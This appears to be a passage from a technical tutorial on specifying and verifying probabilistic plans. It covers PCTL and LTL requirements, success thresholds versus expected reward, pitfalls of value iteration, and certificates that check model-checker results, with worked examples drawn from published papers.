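In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker build most of their conditions from three operators. Here a and b are facts that are true or false in each state.

- F b ("eventually b") is true of a run if b is true in at least one of its states.
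- G b ("always b") is true of a run if b is true in all of its states.
- a U b ("a until b") is true of a run if b is true in some state and a is true in every state before it.

A number on a temporal operator limits how many steps it covers, so "the robot holds the block within three actions with probability at least 0.9" becomes P≥0.9[F≤3 holding]. Runs are infinite in this notation, so a plan that stops counts as staying in its last state forever.

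The operators can also be nested, and their order matters. F holding is true even if the robot picks up the block and drops it a moment later. F G holding requires that from some point on the robot never lets go. G F holding requires the robot to hold a block infinitely often, which would suit a robot on a production line.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) allows any such combination, together with "and", "or" and "not". A single P outside the formula gives the probability of the runs that meet it, so LTL cannot put one probability inside another. In *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, each temporal operator has its own P directly around it, so P[G F b] is not a PCTL formula. A PCTL formula with a P around it is true in a state if the runs that start there meet the condition with high enough probability, and it can appear inside another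 condition.

### Three requirements in plain language

Song, Feng and Zhang, in *Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-safe Objectives*, use PCTL formulas as planning goals and give several patterns that come up in practice. One is that an alarm should stay on until the problem is solved, with probability greater than 0.95:

$$P_{>0.95}[\,\text{alarmOn} \;\mathrm{U}\; (\text{alarmOff} \wedge \text{solved})\,]$$

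"Until" is stronger here than in everyday English, because it also requires the problem to be solved eventually. A run in which the alarm rings forever and the problem is never solved fails the requirement. A user who only wants the alarm not to stop before the problem is solved needs *weak until*, which also accepts that run.

Another pattern is that if an error occurs, the system will eventually solve it with probability greater than 0.95. Song and colleagues write this as

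$$\text{error} \Rightarrow P_{>0.95}[\,\mathrm{F}\ \text{solved}\,]$$

This formula is too weak. By their definition, a model satisfies a formula if its initial state does, and an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A system that starts without an error therefore satisfies the formula even if it never solves any of the errors that occur later. The formula needs an "always" around it:

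$$P_{\ge 1}[\,\mathrm{G}\,(\text{error} \Rightarrow P_{>0.95}[\,\mathrm{F}\ \text{solved}\,])\,]$$

The third requirement is about a robot's battery. With probability greater than 0.99, whenever the battery runs out during the robot's lifetime of m steps, it will be fully charged again within n steps:

$$P_{>0.99}[\,\mathrm{G}^{\le m}(\text{empty} \Rightarrow P_{\ge 1}[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le n}\ \text{charged}\,])\,]$$

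The inner P makes the formula stricter than it looks. Suppose the battery is certain to run out exactly once, and the robot then gets charged in time with probability 0.995. If we delete the inner P and read the rest as an LTL formula, the robot meets the requirement, because 99.5% of its runs satisfy that formula. The PCTL formula instead requires that the robot only enter states from which charging in time has probability 1. Every run of this robot includes a state where that probability is lower, so the outer probability is 0. The plain-language sentence fits either reading, so whoever writes the formula has to ask the user which one they meant.

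Nested formulas also make planning harder. If policies may use the whole history, no algorithm can decide, for every PCTL formula and every finite MDP, whether some policy satisfies the formula. Song and colleagues prove that the question is decidable for *co-safe* formulas, even when policies may use the whole history and choose actions at random. Roughly, a formula is co-safe if a finite initial part of the behaviour is enough to show that it is true.

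### Some policy or every policy

The formulas so far don't specify who chooses the actions. With a fixed policy, each condition ψ has one probability. If no policy is fixed, the question in planning is whether *some* policy for the model meets the requirement, while in verification it is usually whether *every* policy does.

The second question makes sense when the choices in the model aren't the agent's. Kwiatkowska and Parker give as examples the order in which the parts of a system take turns and details the designer has left open. BURIDAN's plans with unordered actions are a small case of this, so BURIDAN's assessor reports the lowest probability over all permitted orders.

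In a finite MDP whose state the agent can see, both questions come down to the highest and the lowest probability of ψ over all policies:

| | At least p | At most p |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets it | highest probability ≥ p | lowest probability ≤ p |
| Every policy meets it | lowest probability ≥ p | highest probability ≤ p |

The PRISM manual page *Adversaries* gives the example query `Pmax=? [F "error"]` for PRISM, a program that checks such requirements. This query computes the highest probability of an error under any policy, which is the number needed to show that errors are rare whichever policy is followed.

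It is easy to check the wrong probability. If the model lets the robot choose its actions freely, one policy is to dry the gripper forever, so the lowest probability of holding the block under any policy is 0. "Every policy meets 0.9" is then false, but this is no evidence against the user's intended plan. The opposite mistake, relying on a highest probability of 0.95 that depends on a choice the agent doesn't control, is worse because the actual probability may be lower.

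When the agent makes some choices and another player makes others, the model is a *stochastic game*. The question is whether the agent has a policy that meets the requirement whatever the other player does.

A requirement may also have several parts, and the same policy has to meet all of them. Song and colleagues give the example of a gambler who starts with 10 credits and has a machine with two buttons. The optimistic button wins 10 or loses 8 with equal probability. The pessimistic button wins 2 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 otherwise. The gambler wants a probability above 0.2 of reaching 20 credits and also a limit on the risk of losing everything. Some logics for games let the gambler use one strategy for the first half of this requirement and another for the second, so the formula can be true when no single strategy does both. (In this game one strategy does. The pessimistic button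 gains a credit per round on average, and someone who presses nothing else reaches 20 credits almost every time.)

### Reaching the goal through the hazard

Kwiatkowska and Parker's running example shows how a reasonable-looking requirement can go wrong. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its goal is the bottom right corner, and the top middle square is a hazard. If the robot heads east, it eventually enters the hazard. If it then turns south, it reaches the bottom middle square, next to the goal, with probability 0.5 and otherwise gets stuck in the top right corner. If it heads south at the start, it gets stuck in the bottom left corner with probability 0.8, and enters the hazard or the bottom middle square with probability 0.1 each.

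Suppose the user asks for P≥0.4[F goal]. The highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.5, so a policy that meets the requirement exists, which is to go east and then south. The proof is correct, but every successful run goes through the hazard. The requirement didn't mention the hazard, so the planner didn't have to avoid it.

Kwiatkowska and Parker also compute the highest probability that the robot never enters the hazard and visits the goal again and again, written (G ¬hazard) ∧ (G F goal). It is 0.1, so no policy meets both conditions with a probability near 0.4. The user needs to know this before sending the robot out.

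It might seem safer to give each condition its own threshold. Kwiatkowska and Parker do this with

$$P_{\ge 0.7}[\,\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{hazard}\,] \;\wedge\; P_{\ge 0.2}[\,\mathrm{G\,F}\ \text{goal}\,]$$

Always going east at the start avoids the hazard with probability 0, and always going south reaches the goal with probability at most 0.15, so neither policy meets both thresholds. A policy that chooses between them at random does, avoiding the hazard with probability 0.7 and reaching the goal with probability about 0.228. But in most of the runs that avoid the hazard, the robot gets stuck in the bottom left corner and never reaches the goal. It does both with a probability of only about 0.078, so about two thirds of the runs that reach the goal go through the hazard. If the user wants the robot to reach the goal without going through the hazard, both conditions have to go inside the same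 P operator.

Separate thresholds are the right choice when each condition matters on its own. The user then has to know which pairs of thresholds a single policy can meet. The best achievable pairs of probabilities form a *Pareto curve*, along which raising one probability lowers the other. In the grid, some policy avoids the hazard with probability 0.8 and some policy reaches the goal with probability 0.4, but no policy does both. A policy that avoids the hazard with probability 0.8 can reach the goal with probability at most about 0.19.

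### Success probability and expected reward

Maximising expected reward, the usual aim in work on MDPs, can lead to a different plan from setting a threshold.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 50. One plan succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs 1, and another succeeds with probability 0.99 and costs 10. Their expected values are

$$0.90 \times 50 - 1 = 44 \qquad\qquad 0.99 \times 50 - 10 = 39.5$$

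The first plan is therefore optimal, although it fails ten times as often as the second. The second becomes better only if the goal is worth more than 100, because it costs 9 more and raises the probability of success by 0.09. By setting the reward at 50, the user has valued each percentage point of success at half a unit of cost, perhaps without thinking about it. We can't infer anything about a policy's success probability from a proof that it is optimal unless the rewards measure only that probability.

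A plan's expected value equals its probability of success if reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) use these rewards in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*. The equality holds only if the rewards are not discounted. Many planners multiply a reward by some factor, such as 0.95, for each step taken to reach it. With that factor, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 after one step scores 0.855, while a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99 after five steps scores only about 0.77.

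Expected reward takes costs into account, which matters because a plan that greatly increases cost to gain the last tenth of a percent of success probability is usually a bad plan. But it needs a numerical penalty for failure, and users often can't name one. Expected reward also combines well with a probability requirement. For example, a user can require a success probability of at least 0.95 and choose the plan with the lowest expected cost that meets it.

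### Dead ends

A common alternative is to leave out the reward and minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal. This works if some plan reaches the goal with probability 1. Kwiatkowska and Parker label the two corners of the grid where the robot gets stuck as a second goal, and the lowest expected number of moves to reach this second goal is 19/15.

Expected cost stops working as a criterion when dead ends are unavoidable. By convention, a run that never reaches the goal usually has infinite cost, since otherwise the lowest-cost plan might be to give up at once. Any positive probability of such a run makes the expected cost infinite. In the grid, no policy reaches the first goal with probability above 0.5, so the expected number of moves is infinite under every policy, and comparing expected costs doesn't separate good policies from hopeless ones.

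One fix is to add a large but finite penalty, D, to the cost of any run that ends in a dead end. This penalty is equivalent to the price described earlier. The two plans above then have expected costs of 1 + 0.10D and 10 + 0.01D, so the more reliable one is better if D is more than 100.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), proposed a different aim, which Steinmetz and colleagues describe as finding the cheapest policy among those with the highest probability of reaching the goal. This aim doesn't require assigning a cost to failure, but no saving, however large, can make up for even the smallest loss of probability. For example, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9901 and costs a million is preferred to one that succeeds with probability 0.99 and costs 1.

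Steinmetz and colleagues found that researchers had hardly tested algorithms for finding the exact highest probability of reaching the goal, so they ran a large comparison. They distinguished three tasks. *MaxProb* is to find a policy with the highest probability, *AtLeastProb* is to find one that meets a given threshold or prove that none exists, and *ApproxProb* is to get within a given distance of the highest probability. Their 1,089 test problems came from planning competitions, from transport and exploration problems with limited fuel, energy or money, and from simulated attacks on computer networks. Each program had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem.

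The baseline built every reachable state and computed the probability of success from each. Heuristic search instead starts by assuming that success is certain from every state, follows whichever policy looks best, and corrects its estimates as it goes, so it may leave much of the model unexplored. Even with this crude starting assumption, it solved 9% more problems than the baseline. The gain was 12% when the programs could recognise some dead ends in advance, which they did by assuming that the agent could choose the outcome of each action. If the agent can't reach the goal from a state even then, that state is a dead end.

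In problems with loops, the optimistic assumption can go uncorrected, because two states that lead to each other may each look certain to succeed only because the other does. An earlier method finds such loops and merges their states. Steinmetz and colleagues applied it only to the loops that the current policy uses, and solved 32% more problems with loops.

When a requirement sets a threshold for the probability of success, a program that keeps a lower and an upper bound on the highest achievable probability can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches the threshold or the upper bound falls below it. Stopping early let the programs solve 8% more problems with a threshold of 0.2 and 7% more with 0.9. Thresholds in the middle were harder, except for the network attacks, whose success probabilities are low. The programs could quickly show that an attack succeeds with probability below 0.2, but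 took a long time to get the upper bound below 0.1.

These figures describe the programs of 2016, and even the best of them failed to find the exact maximum for about a quarter of the problems. A user who only needs to know whether 0.9 is attainable should therefore ask that instead of asking for the best possible plan.

### Budgets

Steinmetz and colleagues also consider plans that must reach the goal within a fixed budget. They add the remaining budget to the state, and a run that exceeds the budget fails. A deadline is the special case in which each action has a cost of 1.

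A budget for each run is a different requirement from a limit on the *expected* cost. A plan with an expected cost of 10 may cost 1 in most runs and 1,000 in a few. If the money runs out at 20, the requirement should be that the robot reaches the goal for at most 20 with probability at least p. Budgets also change which criteria from the previous section are available. The gripper plan that keeps trying until it holds the block succeeds almost surely, but with a budget of three pickups its success probability is about 0.962. If every action costs something, a budget rules out endless loops, so each run ends either at the goal or in failure.

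### Using the plan twenty times

A success probability is for one run, while most useful plans run many times. The gripper plan that dries first succeeds with probability 0.923. If the robot carries it out 20 times and the runs are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is

$$0.923^{20} \approx 0.20$$

For all 20 runs to succeed with probability 0.9, each run has to succeed with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.9947. The failure probability per run has to drop from 0.077 to 0.0053, a factor of more than 14.

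This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may well be false. Without that assumption we can still use the *union bound*, by which the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 20 × 0.077 = 1.54, which is no help because every probability is at most 1. If we know only that each run succeeds with probability 0.923, the probability of 20 successes could be anything from 0 to 0.923. It is 0.923 if the runs in a series always all succeed or all fail, and 0 if every series of 20 contains at least one failure.

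Independence between runs matters much less when the plan is reliable. If each run fails with probability at most 0.005, then by the union bound all 20 runs succeed with probability at least 0.9, even if the runs are dependent. Assuming independence would lower the required success probability per run only slightly, from 0.995 to 0.9947. Someone who can build a plan that reliable should use the union bound, because it avoids an assumption that is hard to check.

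Whether one failure in 20 runs matters depends on its consequences. If the runs are independent, the same plan has at most three failures in 20 runs with probability about 0.94. The user may be happy with this if a failed pickup means that someone has to put the block back. If it means a broken block that can't be replaced, the relevant number is 0.20, the probability that all 20 runs succeed.

A system that runs indefinitely usually cannot meet the requirement "it never fails". If each run fails with at least some fixed positive probability, regardless of what happened before, the probability of never failing approaches 0 as the number of runs grows. This is why the battery requirement above needs the lifetime m. Without such a limit, the user has to accept some failures and require the system to recover from each one.

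### Where the threshold comes from

The papers discussed here use many thresholds. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example that the probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds is at most one in a million. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker can break into a server that holds customer data with probability greater than 0.01. The policy in this example is the attacker's, so a defender wants the attacker's highest probability of success to be low. These thresholds are illustrations, and none comes with an argument for why it isn't ten times higher or lower. In a real application somebody has to supply that argument, because the threshold is an input to the proof.

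One argument starts from the stakes. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a success gains V and a failure loses L, with the cost of acting included in both. Carrying out the plan is better than doing nothing if pV is at least (1 − p)L, which gives

$$p \ge \frac{L}{V + L}$$

A threshold of 0.9 is therefore right if a failure is nine times as bad as a success is good. Choosing a threshold this way relies on expected value, so the user still has to weigh failure against success, which a threshold was supposed to avoid, but a rough estimate is enough. A user who can't say whether the ratio is 80 or 120 can still conclude that 0.9 is too low.

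The number of uses can also help set the required probability. If airbags have to deploy a million times a year, a failure probability of one in a million allows an average of one failure a year. People can more easily discuss whether one failure a year is acceptable than whether a probability of one in a million is. The plan can also be compared with whatever it replaces. If a person now picks up the block 97 times in 100, it would be odd to accept a robot that succeeds with probability 0.923 unless it is much cheaper or the job is dangerous.

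None of these arguments gives an exact threshold. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.899 is hardly worse than one that succeeds with probability 0.901, although only the second meets a threshold of 0.9. So it makes sense to report the computed probability as well as whether the plan meets the threshold.

Kwiatkowska and Parker note that people often ask for the highest achievable probability instead of setting a threshold. This avoids thresholds that no policy can meet. But a user who first learns that the best plan reaches 0.923 may decide that 0.92 was enough all along. It is better to write down the lowest acceptable probability before running the query, and to treat a maximum below it as a reason to change the gripper, the task or the decision to use a robot.

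## Computing the success probability and proving the result

The plan that dries the gripper first has six runs, few enough to list in a table. A plan with no limit on retries has infinitely many, so programs compute its success probability state by state instead.

Suppose each pickup succeeds with probability 0.95, leaves the block where it was with probability 0.04, and knocks it out of reach for good with probability 0.01. The robot sees which of these happened and tries again after a harmless miss. The model has three states: *trying*, *holding* and *lost*. Let x be the probability of success from *trying*. After one pickup the robot holds the block, or is back where it started with the same probability x, or has lost the block:

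$$x = 0.95 \cdot 1 + 0.04 \cdot x + 0.01 \cdot 0$$

The solution is x = 0.95/0.96, or about 0.9896. *Probabilistic model checkers* such as PRISM and Storm solve systems of such equations, with one unknown per state, for models with up to millions of states. They need a finite model, and the method described here also assumes that the agent can observe the state.

### Building the model

Users usually write a short description instead of listing the states. It contains some variables and, for each action, the conditions under which the agent can take it and the ways it may change the variables. The program starts from the initial state, works out every possible outcome of every available action, and adds each new state to a list. It then does the same for each state on the list until it finds no new ones.

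The list can become very long. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts allow 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. Storing one eight-byte number for each takes over 8 gigabytes. Researchers call this the *state space explosion*. A requirement such as a budget can make it worse, because it multiplies the number of states by the number of amounts that may be left.

The running time of every later step depends on the number of states, but programs often run out of memory before running time becomes a problem. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) tried to enlarge several standard test models until the numerical part took more than a second, but the programs ran out of memory while still building the list of states.

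### Finding the zeros and ones

The program can find the states with success probability 0 or 1 without doing any arithmetic. A state has success probability 0 if no sequence of outcomes leads from it to the goal, and the program finds all such states by searching backwards from the goal. To find the states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, it deletes every state that can't reach the goal, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The remaining states are those with a strong cyclic plan.

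Both searches use only the list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities. In the example, *lost* gets 0 and *holding* gets 1. If pickups never lost the block, *trying* would also get 1, and no further calculation would be needed.

### The Bellman equations

For the remaining states, the program has to solve equations like the one for x. When the agent has a choice of actions, the highest probability of success satisfies

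$$x_s = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{s'}$$

with x = 1 in goal states. These are the *Bellman equations*. They state that the best value in a state is the best average value that one action can lead to. With "min" in place of "max" they describe the lowest probability over all policies, and for a fixed policy there is nothing to maximise.

*Linear programming* solves them exactly by finding the smallest values x_s that are at least the sum on the right for every state and action. It takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, note that it seems unable to handle large systems. *Policy iteration* starts from some policy, solves the equations for that policy, switches to a better action wherever the solution shows one, and repeats.

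Most model checkers use *value iteration*, which is easier to program. It starts with 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equations to get new ones. For the pickup, the first four rounds give 0.95, 0.988, 0.98952 and 0.98958, the last of which is correct to five decimal places. After k rounds, the value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. It therefore approaches the true value from below, and the program needs a rule for when to stop.

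### Stopping too early

The usual rule is to stop when a round changes the values by less than some small amount. This rule can fail badly. Suppose a robot is waiting for a valve to open. Each minute, the valve opens with probability 0.0005, jams for good with probability 0.0005, and otherwise stays as it is. Opening and jamming are equally likely, so the valve eventually opens with probability 0.5. Value iteration repeats the assignment

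$$x := 0.999\,x + 0.0005$$

From a starting value of 0, the first round gives 0.0005. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would stop here and report 0.0005, a thousandth of the true value.

A smaller limit reduces the error but doesn't make the rule valid. In this model the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. Hartmanns and Kaminski give 10⁻⁶ as the default in most probabilistic model checkers, and with that limit the program reports about 0.499, which is wrong by nearly 0.001. Measuring the change relative to the current value doesn't solve the problem either. With a relative limit of 0.001, the program stops at about 0.25. For any fixed limit, a model that progresses slowly enough would make the program stop too early.

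The number that value iteration returns is still a lower bound, apart from rounding errors, so if it is above the threshold for success, the plan meets the requirement. The number can mislead when a requirement sets an upper limit on a probability. If the probability of the valve jamming must be at most 0.01, a user would get the same 0.0005 from the same calculation and wrongly accept a valve that jams half the time.

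Established programs have made this mistake. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tested three of them on an MDP with 41 states, where the correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC returned 0. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks, so the problem isn't confined to models built to cause it. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), until a few years earlier nobody had a rule with a guarantee, even for the probability of reaching a goal. In 2019, Hartmanns and Kaminski wrote that several model checkers still used the unsound rule by default, so anyone who relies on a computed probability should check which method produced it.

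### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's fix, *interval iteration*, runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The values from 0 stay below the true probability, and those from 1 stay above it. For the valve, one round gives 0.0005 and 0.9995, so the user can see that almost any probability is still possible. The gap shrinks by 0.1% each round and falls below 0.001 after 6,905 rounds.

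The upper values can get stuck, however. Give the robot in the pickup example a second action, waiting, which changes nothing. The equation for the highest probability becomes

$$x = \max(x,\; 0.95 + 0.04x)$$

Every number from 0.9896 to 1 solves the equation, so an upper value that starts at 1 stays there. Longer loops cause the same problem, as they did in Steinmetz and colleagues' heuristic search.

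An *end component* is a set of states and actions within which some policy can stay forever, moving between any of the states. Haddad and Monmege merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. This doesn't change the highest probability of success, because an agent that stays in the component forever never reaches the goal. In the example, merging removes waiting, and the upper value then falls to 0.9896.

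They also prove how fast the gap closes. After merging, there is a number I such that every policy has, from every undecided state, a path of at most I steps to a state where the outcome is settled. If η is the smallest positive probability in the model, the probability of still being undecided after nI steps is at most

$$(1 - \eta^{I})^n$$

This is the earlier argument for strong cyclic plans, applied to every policy at once. The bound always tends to 0, but it can do so very slowly. If success takes 20 heads in a row and every failure sends the agent back to the start, η^I is about one in a million.

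Two later methods are designed to avoid some of this work. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) derives upper bounds during the iteration, instead of starting from 1, by tracking the probability that a run is still undecided. In the valve example, this probability is 0.999 after one round, so the true value u satisfies u ≤ 0.0005 + 0.999u, which gives u ≤ 0.5.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's *optimistic value iteration* runs ordinary value iteration until it would normally stop, adds a small amount to every value to guess an upper bound, and tests the guess with one more round. If no value goes up, the guess is a proven upper bound. For the valve, the first guess would be 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015. The next round raises it to 0.0019985, so the program rejects the guess and continues iterating from the lower value. Once the lower value has passed 0.499, the guess is above 0.5 and passes the test.

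They compared the methods on 94 benchmark problems, half about probabilities and half about expected rewards. Every method except ordinary value iteration was correct on all the problems that had a reference result. In most cases their method took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, and where it took much longer, ordinary value iteration had often given a wrong answer. Their method is not guaranteed to stop, although it did on every model they tried.

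### A certificate for the upper bound

Even when an algorithm is sound, the user must still trust the large program that implements it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a model checker can go wrong: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in other software it calls. The paper proposes that the model checker output a *certificate* with each result, a small amount of data that lets a much simpler program confirm the result regardless of how the model checker found it.

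Write B for the operation that value iteration repeats. It takes a value for each state and returns the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations, with 1 for goal states. B is *monotone*, which means that raising some of the values it receives never lowers any of the values it returns. The Knaster–Tarski theorem covers monotone operations on sets such as the lists of numbers between 0 and 1. It states that B has a least *fixed point*, a list of values that B leaves unchanged and that is nowhere above any other such list, and that

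$$\text{least fixed point of } B \;=\; \inf\,\{x : B(x) \le x\}$$

where ≤ has to hold in every state. The least fixed point of B is the list of true probabilities. Any x that B doesn't increase belongs to the set on the right, so it can't be below the greatest lower bound of that set. Therefore

$$B(x) \le x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{true probability from } s \le x_s \text{ for every state } s$$

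For this particular B, we can also show directly that the true probability is at most x. The list 0, which has a zero for every state, is at most x. Applying B to both sides gives B(0) ≤ B(x) ≤ x, applying it again gives B(B(0)) ≤ x, and so on. After n applications, the left side is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n − 1 steps. Its limit, the true probability, is therefore also at most x.

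The certificate consists only of the values x. A program checks it by applying B once and comparing the result with x in every state. If the upper bound on the success probability must hold for every policy, B takes the maximum over actions.

Upper bounds on the true values form a valid certificate only if B doesn't raise any of them. Suppose state s always leads to state t, and t leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each. Both true values are 0.5. The values 0.5 for s and 0.9 for t are correct upper bounds, but B raises the value of s to 0.9, so they aren't a valid certificate. This is why optimistic value iteration may fail to recognise a correct upper bound.

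### Why a lower bound needs a ranking function

B(x) ≥ x does not prove that x is a lower bound on the success probability. A counterexample is a state that isn't a goal and whose only action leads back to itself. The Bellman equation for this state is x = x, so a claimed value of 1 passes the test because it is compared only with itself. But the agent never reaches the goal from this state, so the true probability is 0.

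Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a *ranking function* r, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Goal states may have rank 0. For a fixed policy, every other state must satisfy

$$r(s) \;\ge\; 1 + \min_{s'} r(s')$$

where s′ ranges over the states that may come next. Any state with a claimed value above 0 must have a finite rank. A state with a finite rank then has a possible next state with a smaller rank, which has one with a smaller rank still, and so on down to the goal. The looping state would need r ≥ 1 + r, which only infinity satisfies, so the checker rejects any positive value for it.

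These conditions are enough to prove the lower bound. Suppose we end a run when it reaches the goal or a state with claimed value 0. Because B(x) ≥ x, the claimed value of a state is at most the average claimed value after one step and, by repeating the argument, after n steps. This average is at most the probability that the run has reached the goal plus the probability that it hasn't ended. The second probability tends to 0 as n grows, because every state in which the run can continue has a finite rank and so a path to the goal. The claimed value is therefore at most the probability of reaching the goal.

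When the agent has a choice, the conditions depend on the claim. A proof that *every* policy succeeds with at least a given probability requires every action in a state with a finite rank to have a possible step to a smaller rank. A proof that *some* policy does requires only one such action in each of these states, but the average value after that action must be at least the claimed value x_s. The certificate can also name a policy, and the bound then applies to that policy. A user who intends to run a particular plan needs a certificate that names it, because a bound on the highest probability any policy achieves may not hold for that plan.

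### The pickup, certified

For the pickup example, a certificate that encloses the true probability looks like this:

| State | Upper value | Lower value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| trying | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| holding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lost | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

Only *trying* needs any arithmetic. One Bellman step from each value gives

$$0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.99 = 0.9896 \le 0.99 \qquad\qquad 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.98 = 0.9892 \ge 0.98$$

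The rank is valid because one outcome of a pickup is *holding*, which has rank 0. The success probability is therefore between 0.98 and 0.99, and the proof didn't require solving the equation.

Applying B to both sides of an inequality preserves it, so the results of the step are also valid bounds, and the probability is between 0.9892 and 0.9896. The new upper bound proves that the plan misses a threshold of 0.99, whereas the original upper bound of 0.99 left open whether the plan met it exactly.

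Suppose the robot can also wait, and a faulty program outputs the false claim that some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.995. One Bellman step gives 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.995 = 0.9898 for a pickup and 0.995 for waiting. The larger value is 0.995, so the claim passes the Bellman test. But only waiting supports that value, and waiting leads back to the same state, so *trying* can't have a finite rank and the checker rejects the claim. With the correct bound of 0.98, the pickup supports the claim and gives *trying* its rank of 1.

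Chatterjee and colleagues have similar certificates for the expected cost of reaching the goal, but the equations for expected cost can have a false infinite solution. Suppose each pickup costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.95, and the agent can try again after every failure. The expected cost then satisfies c = 1 + 0.05c. The true value is about 1.05, but c = ∞ also satisfies the equation. A certificate that claims an infinite cost must therefore include ranks which show that the agent may fail to reach the goal.

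### A checker with its own proof

For every finite MDP, the certificates are *sound*, meaning that a valid certificate never supports a false bound, and *complete*, meaning that every true bound has a certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues formalised the soundness proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also used Isabelle to prove the checking algorithm correct and to generate from it a Standard ML program that calculates with exact fractions.

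They then extended Storm to produce certificates and tested it on 366 problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of models and requirements. Those models have no end components that cause difficulties, so they added 71 problems with models that have them. Each attempt had 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory, and the lower and upper values had to agree to within one part in a million.

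Exact policy iteration produced only valid certificates. Ordinary interval iteration, which uses the computer's rounded numbers, produced many invalid ones. Near the true value, each round changes the numbers so little that rounding can push one to the wrong side, and the exact check then fails. Two remedies helped. One is to round every lower value down and every upper value up. The other, *smoothing*, mixes some of the old value into the new one:

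$$x_{\text{new}} = \gamma\, x + (1 - \gamma)\, B(x)$$

Smoothing slows the iteration but keeps the values moving in one direction. The best version combined both remedies with γ = 0.05.

Between them, this version and exact policy iteration certified 396 of 447 problems, and each solved many that the other couldn't. (The two groups of problems add up to only 437, so one of the published figures must be wrong.)

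Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as plain exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than ten million usually ran out of time. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time again and made some more problems exceed the limits. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to a million states, and spent much of its time reading the files.

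For most models of moderate size, computing a certified probability takes a few times as much computation as computing an uncertified one. The extra computation is worthwhile if someone is going to rely on the result. Certificates also help people who write model checkers. Chatterjee and colleagues found bugs in their own additions to Storm when certificates failed the check.

### Several requirements at once

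When one policy has to meet several requirements, separate certificates for the highest probabilities aren't enough, because different policies may achieve them.

Suppose a robot has one block to put on either a red shelf or a blue one, and both actions always work. To prove that a single policy reaches red with probability at least 0.4 and blue with probability at least 0.5, we can give the expected number of times the robot takes each action, say 0.45 for red and 0.55 for blue. We then check that these numbers sum to at most 1, because the robot can act only once, and that each meets its required probability. These numbers also give the policy, which is to choose red with probability 0.45 and blue with probability 0.55.

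If the user asks for a probability of at least 0.6 for each shelf, the proof that no policy can achieve this uses weights instead. With a weight of 1 on each shelf, meeting both requirements would make the weighted sum of the two probabilities at least 1.2, but no policy can bring it above 1.

In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extend both kinds of certificate, which consist of solutions to linear inequalities, to requirements on infinite runs, including everything that LTL can express. For each requirement, the model checker adds to the model an *automaton*, a small machine that keeps track of what has happened so far. It then looks for end components in which the agent can meet a given set of requirements forever. The remaining task, reaching suitable end components with high enough probabilities,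 is the same kind of problem as the shelves.

The certificate has to cover each step. To prove that a set of states is an end component, it assigns two numbers to every state except one, the centre. One number decreases along a path to the centre and the other decreases along a path back from it, so the agent can get from any state in the set to any other. Another ranking function proves that the program hasn't split a larger end component into pieces.

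These certificates can be much larger than those for a single goal, because their size grows exponentially with the number of requirements, though only linearly with the number of states. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether some end component meets all the requirements is NP-complete, so short proofs that no end component does are unlikely to exist in general. The automata can also be large. One of Baier and colleagues' test requirements refers to what happened k steps before an event, and a deterministic automaton for it needs at least 2ᵏ states.

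In about 88% of the 167 models in their experiments, certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time needed to find them. On 165 problems with these more general requirements, certification often took at most twice as long as solving the problem without it, but it took far longer on a few. For a single goal, the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues were faster to compute.

Their tool also finds *witnesses*, which are parts of the model that meet the requirement on their own. For instance, if the threshold for the pickup is 0.9, the first attempt is enough, because it succeeds with probability 0.95 even if we count every retry as a failure. A human reviewer can see from a small witness why the result holds, while a certificate for a million states is only useful to a program.

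### Infinite and continuous models

A list with one number per state is impossible when there are infinitely many states, but a formula can take its place. Let T be a set of states that the agent should avoid, and let V be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 on T. Suppose that in every state outside T

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(\text{next state}) \mid \text{current state } s\,] \;\le\; V(s)$$

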